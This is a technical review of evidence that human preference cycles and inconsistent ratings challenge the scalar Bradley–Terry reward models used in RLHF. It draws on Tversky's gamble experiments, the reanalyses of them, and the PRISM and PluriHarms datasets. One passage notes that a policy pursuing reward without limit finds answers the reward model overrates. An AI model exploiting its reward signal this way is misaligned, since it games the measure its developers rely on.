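# Intransitive and incomparable human judgments as evidence against scalar reward models

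## How pairwise choices become a single score, and when they cannot

A scalar reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number, which is higher for answers that people prefer. Developers use these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers and a language model learns to produce answers of the kind they chose. The method assumes that each answer has one hidden score and that these scores explain people's choices. This assumption can fail when a person prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a preference cycle. The person might also choose differently when asked again, or be unable to rank two answers because they are good in such different ways.

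*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical requirements for a hidden score. Preferences must be complete, meaning that given any two answers the person prefers one, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A pair the person cannot rank violates completeness, and a preference cycle violates transitivity. Real choices also vary between occasions and between people, so most of the theory deals with choice rates, meaning how often people pick one answer over another.

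### How the training works

Comparisons are most useful for tasks that have no checkable answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two poems, and adds that people can judge between two answers long before they could write the better one.

InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, set the pattern for much of the work that followed. The paper that introduced it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors compared several machine-written answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer a person would choose. Third, the language model wrote answers to new prompts,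 the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still presented this sequence as standard.

The last step needs a brake. A language model that pursues the score without limit tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first step. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the quantity to maximise is

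average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the brake. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution. The best policy (a policy is the rule by which a language model assigns probabilities to answers) gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the better answer about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one.

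Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known method for this, direct preference optimization, rearranges this solution so that the policy itself implies a reward, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the method still turns pairwise comparisons into a reward for each answer, so an objection to hidden scores applies to it too.

### The Bradley–Terry model

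The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's own paper of 1952; sports analysts have long used it to rate players from the results of their matches. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The chance that a person chooses A over B is

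P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula is simpler in terms of log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The choice rates depend only on these gaps, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves.

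To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ].

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

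The fitting procedure returns scores even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that these are the Bradley–Terry scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. They also show that if developers draw the winning answers from one source and the losing answers independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model, the comparisons always satisfy Bradley–Terry, so a good fit on such data is not evidence of how people choose.

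The model also doesn't specify why choices vary. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model by assuming that every answer has one true score, that each annotator (a person who labels the pairs) adds a personal bias to that score and then chooses consistently, and that the differences between biases follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution. They note that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the choice itself is random. If A is chosen over B 60% of the time, then, each person may be wavering, or six people in ten may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B.

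### Three conditions of different strength

If log odds are differences between scores, they must cancel on any round trip through the answers:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the converse also holds. If the comparisons connect all the answers and no pair has a unanimous result, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

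Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. A 60% rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds for the first two pairs, so it predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69% instead of 60%. The log odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to 0.41 instead of zero, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three rates. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 57%, 57% and 63%. These predictions miss all three rates, but the scores still rank A above B and B above C, in agreement with every majority.

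This first condition is very demanding. Fang and colleagues note that n answers have n(n − 1)/2 choice rates between them, which Bradley–Terry must match with only n − 1 free scores. Ten answers have 45 rates and 9 free scores. Real people's choices would fit exactly only by coincidence, so a nonzero sum is weak evidence until its size is known.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues explain that the condition holds for a family of models in which the choice rate depends on a difference between scores. The family includes Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic. The example with three rates of 60% just meets the condition. If the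 rate for A over C fell to 55%, the condition would fail and no model in the family could fit the rates. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a fit, however, since Thurstone's model also predicts 69% for A over C in the example.

The weakest condition, weak stochastic transitivity, concerns only which answer wins each pair. As defined in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026), it requires that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. When no pair is exactly tied, this means the majority choices never form a circle. A circle in a group's majority choices is called a Condorcet cycle.

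Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, connect this condition to reward models. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. They do not constrain the size of the gaps between scores or the formula that links those gaps to choice rates. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

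The theorem holds in one direction because a cycle would require each answer to score higher than the next and the last to score higher than the first, which is impossible. In the other direction, if there is no cycle, some answer beats all the others. Otherwise we could keep moving from each answer to one that beats it, and with finitely many answers we would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. We can give the unbeaten answer the top score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

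Rates that satisfy the cycle-sum condition also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which in turn rules out majority cycles. Throughout the table, A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, and only the rate for A over C changes.

| A over C | Log odds sum to zero | Strong stochastic transitivity | No majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | yes | yes | yes |
| 60% | no | yes | yes |
| 55% | no | no | yes |
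| 40% | no | no | no |

In the bottom row, C beats A 60% of the time. Any ranking of the three answers then contradicts at least one majority, so no set of scores can fit the choices, whatever formula is used with it. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A reward model fitted to a clear cycle therefore looks the same as one fitted to three answers people are indifferent between.

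A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Liu and colleagues give the standard example, in which one third of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The same rates could come from a population in which each person wavers, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time, so the rates alone don't show whether individuals are consistent.

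### What a failure of Bradley–Terry leaves standing

In the second and third rows of the table, Bradley–Terry is false, but a scalar reward can still get every majority right. Evidence against Bradley–Terry is therefore not necessarily evidence against scalar rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to find good ones. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the true scores changes the predicted choice rates but not the order. If a developer generates twenty answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any order-preserving version of the score picks the same answer. Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the Bradley–Terry structure with an ordinary classifier. They train it to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, looking at each answer on its own, and use its output as the score.

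The argument holds for a score that ranks the answers correctly, but fitting Bradley–Terry to ill-suited data may not produce such a score. Xing gives a counterexample. In it, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C has a fault that is obvious beside B but hard to notice beside A. The majority is correct for every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. When the data contain each pair equally often, the fit orders answers by their average success rate against the others, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

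This example violates strong stochastic transitivity, the middle condition, and shows why it matters in practice. When the condition holds and all pairs are compared equally often, an answer that beats another also does at least as well against every third answer, so its average win rate is higher and the fitted scores rank the two correctly. Sun and colleagues in effect assume the condition, because they suppose that annotators' accuracy depends only on the true gap between two answers and rises with it. In Xing's example, people judge A against C less accurately even though the gap is larger.

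Because of the drift penalty, the final probabilities in the usual training depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A score with the right order but the wrong gaps will therefore lead to a model that favours the better answers too strongly or too weakly. This is a milder fault than favouring the worse answers, and developers can partly correct it by adjusting β.

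The order-preservation argument does not help with a majority cycle, because a cycle has no correct order to preserve. The argument assumes that a true score exists and is only about how much of it the reward model must recover.

### Why most feedback data cannot show a cycle

The natural way to settle the matter would be to look for cycles in the data that developers use. A researcher would need three answers to the same prompt and a comparison of all three pairs. People must have judged the pairs separately, since a person who ranks three answers cannot produce a cycle. Each pair also needs enough labels to tell a majority from chance.

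*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical perspective, describes the typical sample as one prompt, two answers and one label. Sun and colleagues observe that each answer normally enters a single comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. The data are then disconnected pairs, which cannot form a cycle. Some Bradley–Terry scores will always fit such data, and the resulting reward model is transitive by design.

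Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is of this kind. At each turn a crowdworker saw two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from there, so the next pair responded to a different prompt. The researchers discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, and they kept no ties, so the pairs that workers found hard to rank were the most likely to be left out.

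For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Because the pairs come from a ranking, one contractor's pairs on one prompt can never form a cycle. Annotators for HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset with four answers per prompt, rated each answer by itself. Comparisons derived from any one rating scale cannot form a cycle either, because they only compare numbers. *HelpSteer* (2023) explains that the work of comparing pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, while the work of rating grows only in proportion to it.

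Newer datasets often have more labels per pair without having more pairs per prompt.

- MultiPref has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), but those pairs cover 5,323 prompts. That is fewer than two pairs per prompt on average, and a cycle needs three.
- HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators per sample and two answers per prompt. Its creators removed samples on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely, on the ground that such tasks were too subjective or that annotators had missed something, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports.
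- Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each annotated, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes.

In Community Alignment, many annotators each picked the best of four answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands each choice into three comparisons, pairing the chosen answer with each of the others, but never compares the three losing answers with each other. Pooling many people's choices still cannot reveal a cycle. If 5 people pick A, 3 pick B and 2 pick C from the same set, the pooled comparisons favour A over B by 5 to 3, B over C by 3 to 2, and A over C by 5 to 2. These odds multiply exactly as Bradley–Terry requires, and would do so for any counts, whatever the people's underlying preferences.

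The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed both pairwise comparisons and at least two independent judgments of every answer, and the paper reports that many open datasets meet only one of these requirements. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that four answers per prompt would be enough to reveal cycles, but its comparisons come from attribute scores, not from separate human choices between pairs. Data on whole language models are richer. Sun and colleagues cite more than 1.7 million votes among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. A cycle in these votes would be among models, averaged over many different prompts and voters.

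The number of labels matters as much as the design. If each pair in the two worked examples receives one independent label, the three labels form a cycle by chance 24% of the time in the first example, where A truly beats C, and 28% of the time in the second, where the majorities truly form a cycle. Observing a cycle of single labels is therefore almost no evidence that the majorities are cyclic. It takes about 100 labels per pair to distinguish a 60% rate clearly from 50%, and Toyoda's simulations of a test for weak stochastic transitivity start at that number and go up to 900.

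### Where a misfit can come from

Even a well-established failure of Bradley–Terry, or a real cycle, doesn't show what caused it. The five main possible causes differ in how much they can undermine the idea of a score.

- Random error, such as a slip or a tired guess, pulls choice rates towards 50%, and if it strikes all pairs and both answers alike it cannot reverse a majority, though it produces many accidental cycles in small samples.
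- Uneven attention makes some differences harder to see than others; in Xing's model it breaks the cycle-sum condition by itself, but it turns a majority round only together with some other pull, such as a habit of choosing the first or the better-formatted answer.
- Shifting criteria can create a true cycle within one person, for example when accuracy decides between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A.
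- Disagreement between people can create a Condorcet cycle out of consistent individual rankings, and Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone do not reveal which types of annotator a group contains.
- Options that a person cannot rank still receive a label when the interface demands one, and the label is the same as the one a preference would have left.

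## Tversky's gambles: whether one person's preferences run in a circle

A cycle in one person's preferences would be the most direct evidence against a hidden score, because disagreement between people could not explain it. The best-known evidence for such cycles is an experiment with gambles reported in psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Earlier experiments had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices never form a circle. Tversky therefore designed options that should produce a cycle and tested whether one would appear reliably, rather than whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

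### Five gambles designed to produce a cycle

Each gamble pays a prize if a spinner lands on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chance of winning rises by 1/24, about 4 percentage points, from each gamble to the next, and the prize falls by 25 cents. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the size of the black sector, so small differences in chance were harder to see than small differences in prize.

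Suppose a person choosing between two gambles takes the one with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 3/24, and otherwise takes the one with the larger prize. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Gambles a and c are 2/24 apart, so the person takes a, which pays 50 cents more. Gambles c and e are also 2/24 apart, so the person takes c. But a and e are 4/24 apart, so the person takes e, which has the better chance. The person prefers a to c, c to e, and e to a, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

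Tversky expected only some people to use this rule, so he first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. Each chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and between a and e. He kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose four times per session between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, for a total of 20 choices per pair. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices, and he did not let them declare a tie. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

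Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices. For each of the six, the table gives one cycle, the share of the 20 choices that went each way, and the result of Tversky's test of weak stochastic transitivity.

| Person | Cycle | Choice rates around it | Tversky's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over c, c over e, e over a | 70%, 60%, 85% | p < 0.01 |
| 2 | a over c, c over e, e over a | 65%, 55%, 75% | p < 0.05 |
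| 3 | a over c, c over e, e over a | 70%, 80%, 75% | p < 0.05 |
| 4 | b over c, c over d, d over b | 65%, 70%, 65% | p < 0.01 |
| 5 | b over c, c over e, e over b | 80%, 65%, 70% | p < 0.10 |
| 6 | a over c, c over e, e over a | 90%, 65%, 80% | p < 0.01 |
| 7 and 8 | none, by Tversky's count | | not significant |

All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted. Person 6's majority choices match the rule described above on all ten pairs. In an interview afterwards, person 4 described much the same rule: take the higher prize when the gambles are close, and the better chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this rule could lead to a cycle, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

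The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening questions for three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion on the original set, six when he doubled the difference in the chance of winning between neighboring gambles, and eight when he cut the difference in prize to ten cents.

### A consistent person whose ranking varies

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a circle in a person's choice rates need not come from circular preferences. Their example is an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two places. On Mondays she teaches beside place A, and B is next nearest. On Wednesdays she teaches beside B, and C is next. On Fridays she teaches beside C, and A is next. These three rankings produce a Condorcet cycle when three people in a group hold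 them, and over the term they produce the same circle in her choice rates. Her preferences are not circular on any of these days, because she always ranks the places by distance.

The mixture model of transitive preference turns this idea into a test. It assumes that the person has a complete ranking of the options at each choice and follows it without error, but that the ranking can differ from one choice to the next. The rate at which the person picks x over y is then the total probability of all rankings that put x above y. Five gambles have 120 possible rankings, and the model allows any probability distribution over them.

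The model still rules some things out. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Her ranking puts A below B at most 10% of the time and B below C at most 10% of the time. On the remaining occasions, at least 80% of them, A is above B and B is above C, so A is above C. If she picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain her choices, even though the majorities form no cycle. In general, for any three options,

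P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. With forced choices among up to five options, the mixture model holds exactly when every triangle inequality holds.

Person 3 in Tversky's experiment chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time. Any mixture of rankings would then put a above e at least 60% of the time, but this person chose a over e only 25% of the time. Person 1 is a weaker case. This person chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so any mixture of rankings would put a above e at least 30% of the time, or in 6 of 20 choices. Person 1 chose a over e in 3 of 20 (15%), and chance could easily produce that difference.

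Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight people fell outside the model's bounds, but only person 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), while person 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). Since the eight came from a group of 18, they suggest that the one significant result may be a false positive. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had found a statistical error in the original analysis. On the corrected test, only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. By Regenwetter and colleagues' count, at least 110 later studies nonetheless reported that the experiment had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

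They then turned to data from more than 20 other studies. Among 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, 12 fell outside the bounds, 4 of them significantly, which is about what chance would give. In a study that tested individuals without screening them, none of the five people violated the model, but in another study four of twelve birds did. Finally, they repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using his gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal average payouts, and a third with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student.

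These results are strong evidence against the idea that cyclic preferences are common. They are less decisive about whether anyone has them, because the mixture model is flexible enough to fit people who do. Person 4, who described the threshold rule in the interview, passes the test (p = 0.25). The adviser also has an obvious reason to change her ranking, since she is in a different building, whereas it's less clear why a student's ranking of five gambles would change from one minute to the next.

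### Separating a true cycle from a slip

*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives an example in which the triangle inequality misses cycles. One third of a group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Another third has the reverse cycle, and the last third ranks the options X, Y, Z. The group therefore chooses X over Y two thirds of the time, and Y over Z and X over Z equally often. These rates satisfy every test described so far, even though two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. The same could happen within one person whose preferences change over time.

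He reanalysed data from *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), which gave 100 people 11 triples of gambles, each gamble with three equally likely payouts. In triple 10, X pays £14, £14 or £2, Y always pays £8, and Z pays £21, £6 or £6. X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Each person went through all the pairs twice and ranked the three gambles in each triple between the two rounds.

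Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses the repeated answers to separate true preferences from mistakes. Three pairwise choices can form eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. The model assumes that each person has the same true pattern in both rounds but sometimes makes a mistake. It also assumes that mistakes are independent and that each pair has its own error rate, since some choices are harder than others. The model estimates these error rates and the share of people with each true pattern from the full table of first-round and second-round answers.

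This works because people rarely make the same mistake in both rounds. In triple 10, the estimated error rates are 10% for X against Y, 11% for Y against Z, and 24% for Z against X. If a person truly ranks the gambles Z, Y, X, a single mistake on the last pair produces a cycle. The chance of seeing that cycle is 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.24, or 19%, in one round, but only 4% in both. A person who truly has this cycle shows it in both rounds 37% of the time.

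Birnbaum found convincing evidence of true cycles in 3 of the 11 triples. In all three, some people preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. An estimated 51% of people had this cycle in triple 4, 34% in triple 7 and 38% in triple 10, and the average over all 11 triples was 18%. The estimates for the reverse cycle averaged about 11% but are less certain. In triple 4, for example, the estimate is 37%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 52%. A model without cycles fitted significantly worse in the three triples with convincing evidence and in five others, where an estimated 17% to 29% of people had one of the two cycles.

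All three convincing cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the experiment was designed to produce. In triple 10, seventeen people showed the unexpected cycle in both rounds, and nobody repeated the predicted one. The results support cyclic preferences but contradict the rule that led the researchers to look for them. Birnbaum considers the results more consistent with regret theory, in which people compare what they would get from one gamble with what they would have got from the other.

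Triple 4 has the largest estimate, but the model fits it worst. In the first round 59 people showed the unexpected cycle, but only 39 did in the second. The model assumes that true preferences do not change between rounds, but ranking the gambles in between may have changed them. The model fits triples 7 and 10 well, so they are safer evidence.

### Using the speed of choices

The mixture model and the true-and-error model make different assumptions about how long a preference lasts and whether people make mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), a working paper from Lancaster University, uses response times to try to avoid choosing between these assumptions. The method relies on the well-established findings that people make more errors and take longer when they are close to indifferent. A choice that goes against a person's preference therefore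 tends to be slow.

For each pair, the researchers count how often the person chose x and how often y within a given time limit. If the person chose x at least as often as y within every possible limit, and more often within some, the data reveal a preference for x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution of noise, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices. If the revealed preferences form a circle, no combination of consistent preferences and noise can explain them. The varying rankings of the mixture model can't explain them either, because a person whose values change from moment to moment still has an average value for each option, and those averages cannot form a circle.

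They applied the method to two existing data sets. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between simple lotteries. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner chose 20 times between each pair of five lotteries modelled on Tversky's, with prizes from $400 to $500 in an experimental currency. They looked at all the loops of lotteries for which the method could establish every preference. For the average person, 19.2% of these loops were cyclic in the first data set and 13.8% in the second.

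These figures are shares of each person's loops, not of people. Everyone in the first data set for whom a share could be calculated had at least one such cycle, and so did at least half of those in the second. On this evidence, cycles are widespread, but most of the preferences the method can establish for a person are still transitive.

However, the theorem is about a person's true choice rates and response times, and the second data set has only 20 choices per pair. One of the cycles that the researchers present in detail depends on a 60% choice rate, which is 12 choices against 8, so sampling error could still produce some of these cycles. The method also assumes that speed reflects strength of preference. If people pick a larger prize quickly only because numbers are quick to read, their response times would reflect ease of reading instead.

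Other recent work supports real cycles in a minority of people. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the 1969 data and four replications with two models that allow cycles. For two thirds of the participants about whom these models made predictions, a model that predicts cyclic majorities fitted well and better than the alternatives. The paper also summarises earlier Bayesian analyses, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. They found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of Tversky's eight people and about a quarter of the people in the replications.

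The newest test, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), reports violations of transitivity even under the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. But participants were much more consistent when the display helped them judge each option as a whole.

### From gambles to texts

Tversky had expected the display to have this effect. He argued that people who see options one at a time tend to form an overall impression of each, and such impressions cannot produce a cycle, but people who compare options one feature at a time can end up in one. This matters for judgments of text because annotators may work in either way. Reading two complete answers in turn is closer to forming overall impressions, while using a checklist to compare them on accuracy, then tone, then length is closer to comparing feature by feature.

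Tversky's second experiment is a better guide to how people judge text than the gambles are, because the students evaluated something with no market price. Thirty-six students chose between pairs of college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He selected 15 students whose choices suggested a threshold rule, and built new sets of applicants to fit the threshold he had estimated for each student. In these students' choices, 30.7% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 19.9% expected if their preferences were transitive but noisy. But he had told the students in the instructions that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is close to recommending the threshold rule. Each student also judged each pair only three times, too few to establish a cycle for any one person.

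Judging text can encourage the same rule, because a small loss of accuracy is harder to see than a small gain in fluency, just as the black sectors were harder to compare than the printed prizes. Tversky describes a car buyer who accepts one cheap accessory after another until a $2,089 car costs $2,593, and who then prefers the basic model. An annotator could likewise accept a series of revisions, each slightly more fluent and slightly less accurate than the last, and still prefer the first version to the final one.

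Other features make such cycles less likely. Tversky's options were evenly spaced along a line, with every gain on one attribute matched by a loss on another. Changing the spacing cut the number of people who met his criterion by up to half. Answers sampled from a language model are not arranged this way, and one answer is often simply better. The gamble experiments therefore show that a person can have cyclic preferences, but not how often annotators do. The rates in these experiments come from options that researchers chose to provoke cycles and, in 1969, from people selected for showing them.

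The 1969 design would be hard to repeat with text, because people remember a passage they have read 20 times. Birnbaum's approach is more practical, since it needs many annotators but only two judgments of each pair from each of them.

The human results also may not carry over to labels from language models. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Clear violations of transitivity were rare and occurred only in the versions tuned for chat or for following instructions.

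### Whether a rule of thumb reveals anything about values

The cycle in Tversky's gambles is a poor example of incommensurable values, which are values that no common unit measures. Each gamble has an average payout in dollars, and the five payouts form a simple ranking from a to e. Tversky regarded the threshold rule as an approximation that saves effort and usually comes close to what the person prefers. It fails here because he designed the gambles to exploit it. On this view, the person may have a score for each gamble but not work it out.

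Cycles can also arise when people measure everything in one unit. In Tversky's more general theory, the additive difference model, a person compares two options on each feature, gives each advantage a number of points, and chooses the option with the higher total. Suppose each 25-cent step in the prize is worth 1 point, and a gap of n steps in the chance of winning is worth 0.3 × n² points. For gambles one step apart, the larger prize is worth 1 point and the better chance 0.3. At two steps the points are 2 and 1.2, and at three they are 3 and 2.7, so the person still prefers the larger prize. At four steps they are 4 and 4.8, so the person prefers the better chance. This person counts every difference in the same points but still prefers a to c, c to e, and e to a. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this way of choosing is always transitive only if the points on every feature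 are proportional to the size of the advantage.

An annotator could still use a threshold rule because she believes that two values have no common measure. She might hold that no gain in style can make up for a serious factual error, and consider style only when two answers are about equally accurate. Someone who used the same rule to save time would make the same choices, so we cannot infer an annotator's reason from the cycle. We also would not expect a cycle from someone who finds the options impossible to rank. Person 6 chose a over c 90% of the time and e over a 80% of the time, which looks like a preference in each pair.

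People's reactions to their own cycles are more informative. Most of Tversky's participants said that preferences are and should be transitive. One student who saw his own cyclic choices between applicants said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Yet when he heard the threshold rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose. This suggests that he was using a shortcut, rather than expressing a considered view that the applicants' merits have no common measure. Cyclic patterns in triple 4 fell from 59 to 39 after people had ranked the gambles, which suggests that some of them were also using a shortcut. But 26 people showed the same cycle before and after the ranking, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have defended it.

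## PRISM and PluriHarms: annotators who contradict their own ratings

Birnbaum could tell cycles from slips because each person judged the same gambles twice. Developers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice, so most feedback data cannot show whether a person would give the same label again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated or nearly repeated items in two public datasets and argues that many labels reflect no real preference. If so, a hidden score fitted to those labels would not measure a preference.

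Annotators who judge by a hidden score can still contradict themselves, because the Bradley–Terry model allows a person to pick the lower-scoring answer some of the time. Contradictions are evidence against such a score only if they are too large or too systematic to be noise around a stable value.

### How often annotators contradicted themselves

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the resulting score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be.

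Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. To find them, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

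Many of these pairs are not contradictions. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, and the 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them, so similar requests can differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs deserved different ratings. One of these pairs has a request about how a school records grades and another about what personal details it holds about its pupils. In their more detailed analysis, the person gave the higher rating to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful in 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

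The other three pairs of requests are a better test, because one researcher judged that they differed only in wording. People's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average rating also fell by 15 points between these two wordings, so people may have seen a real difference that the researcher did not. That explanation fits less well for the pair about finding weaknesses in software, because its two versions had almost the same average rating but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

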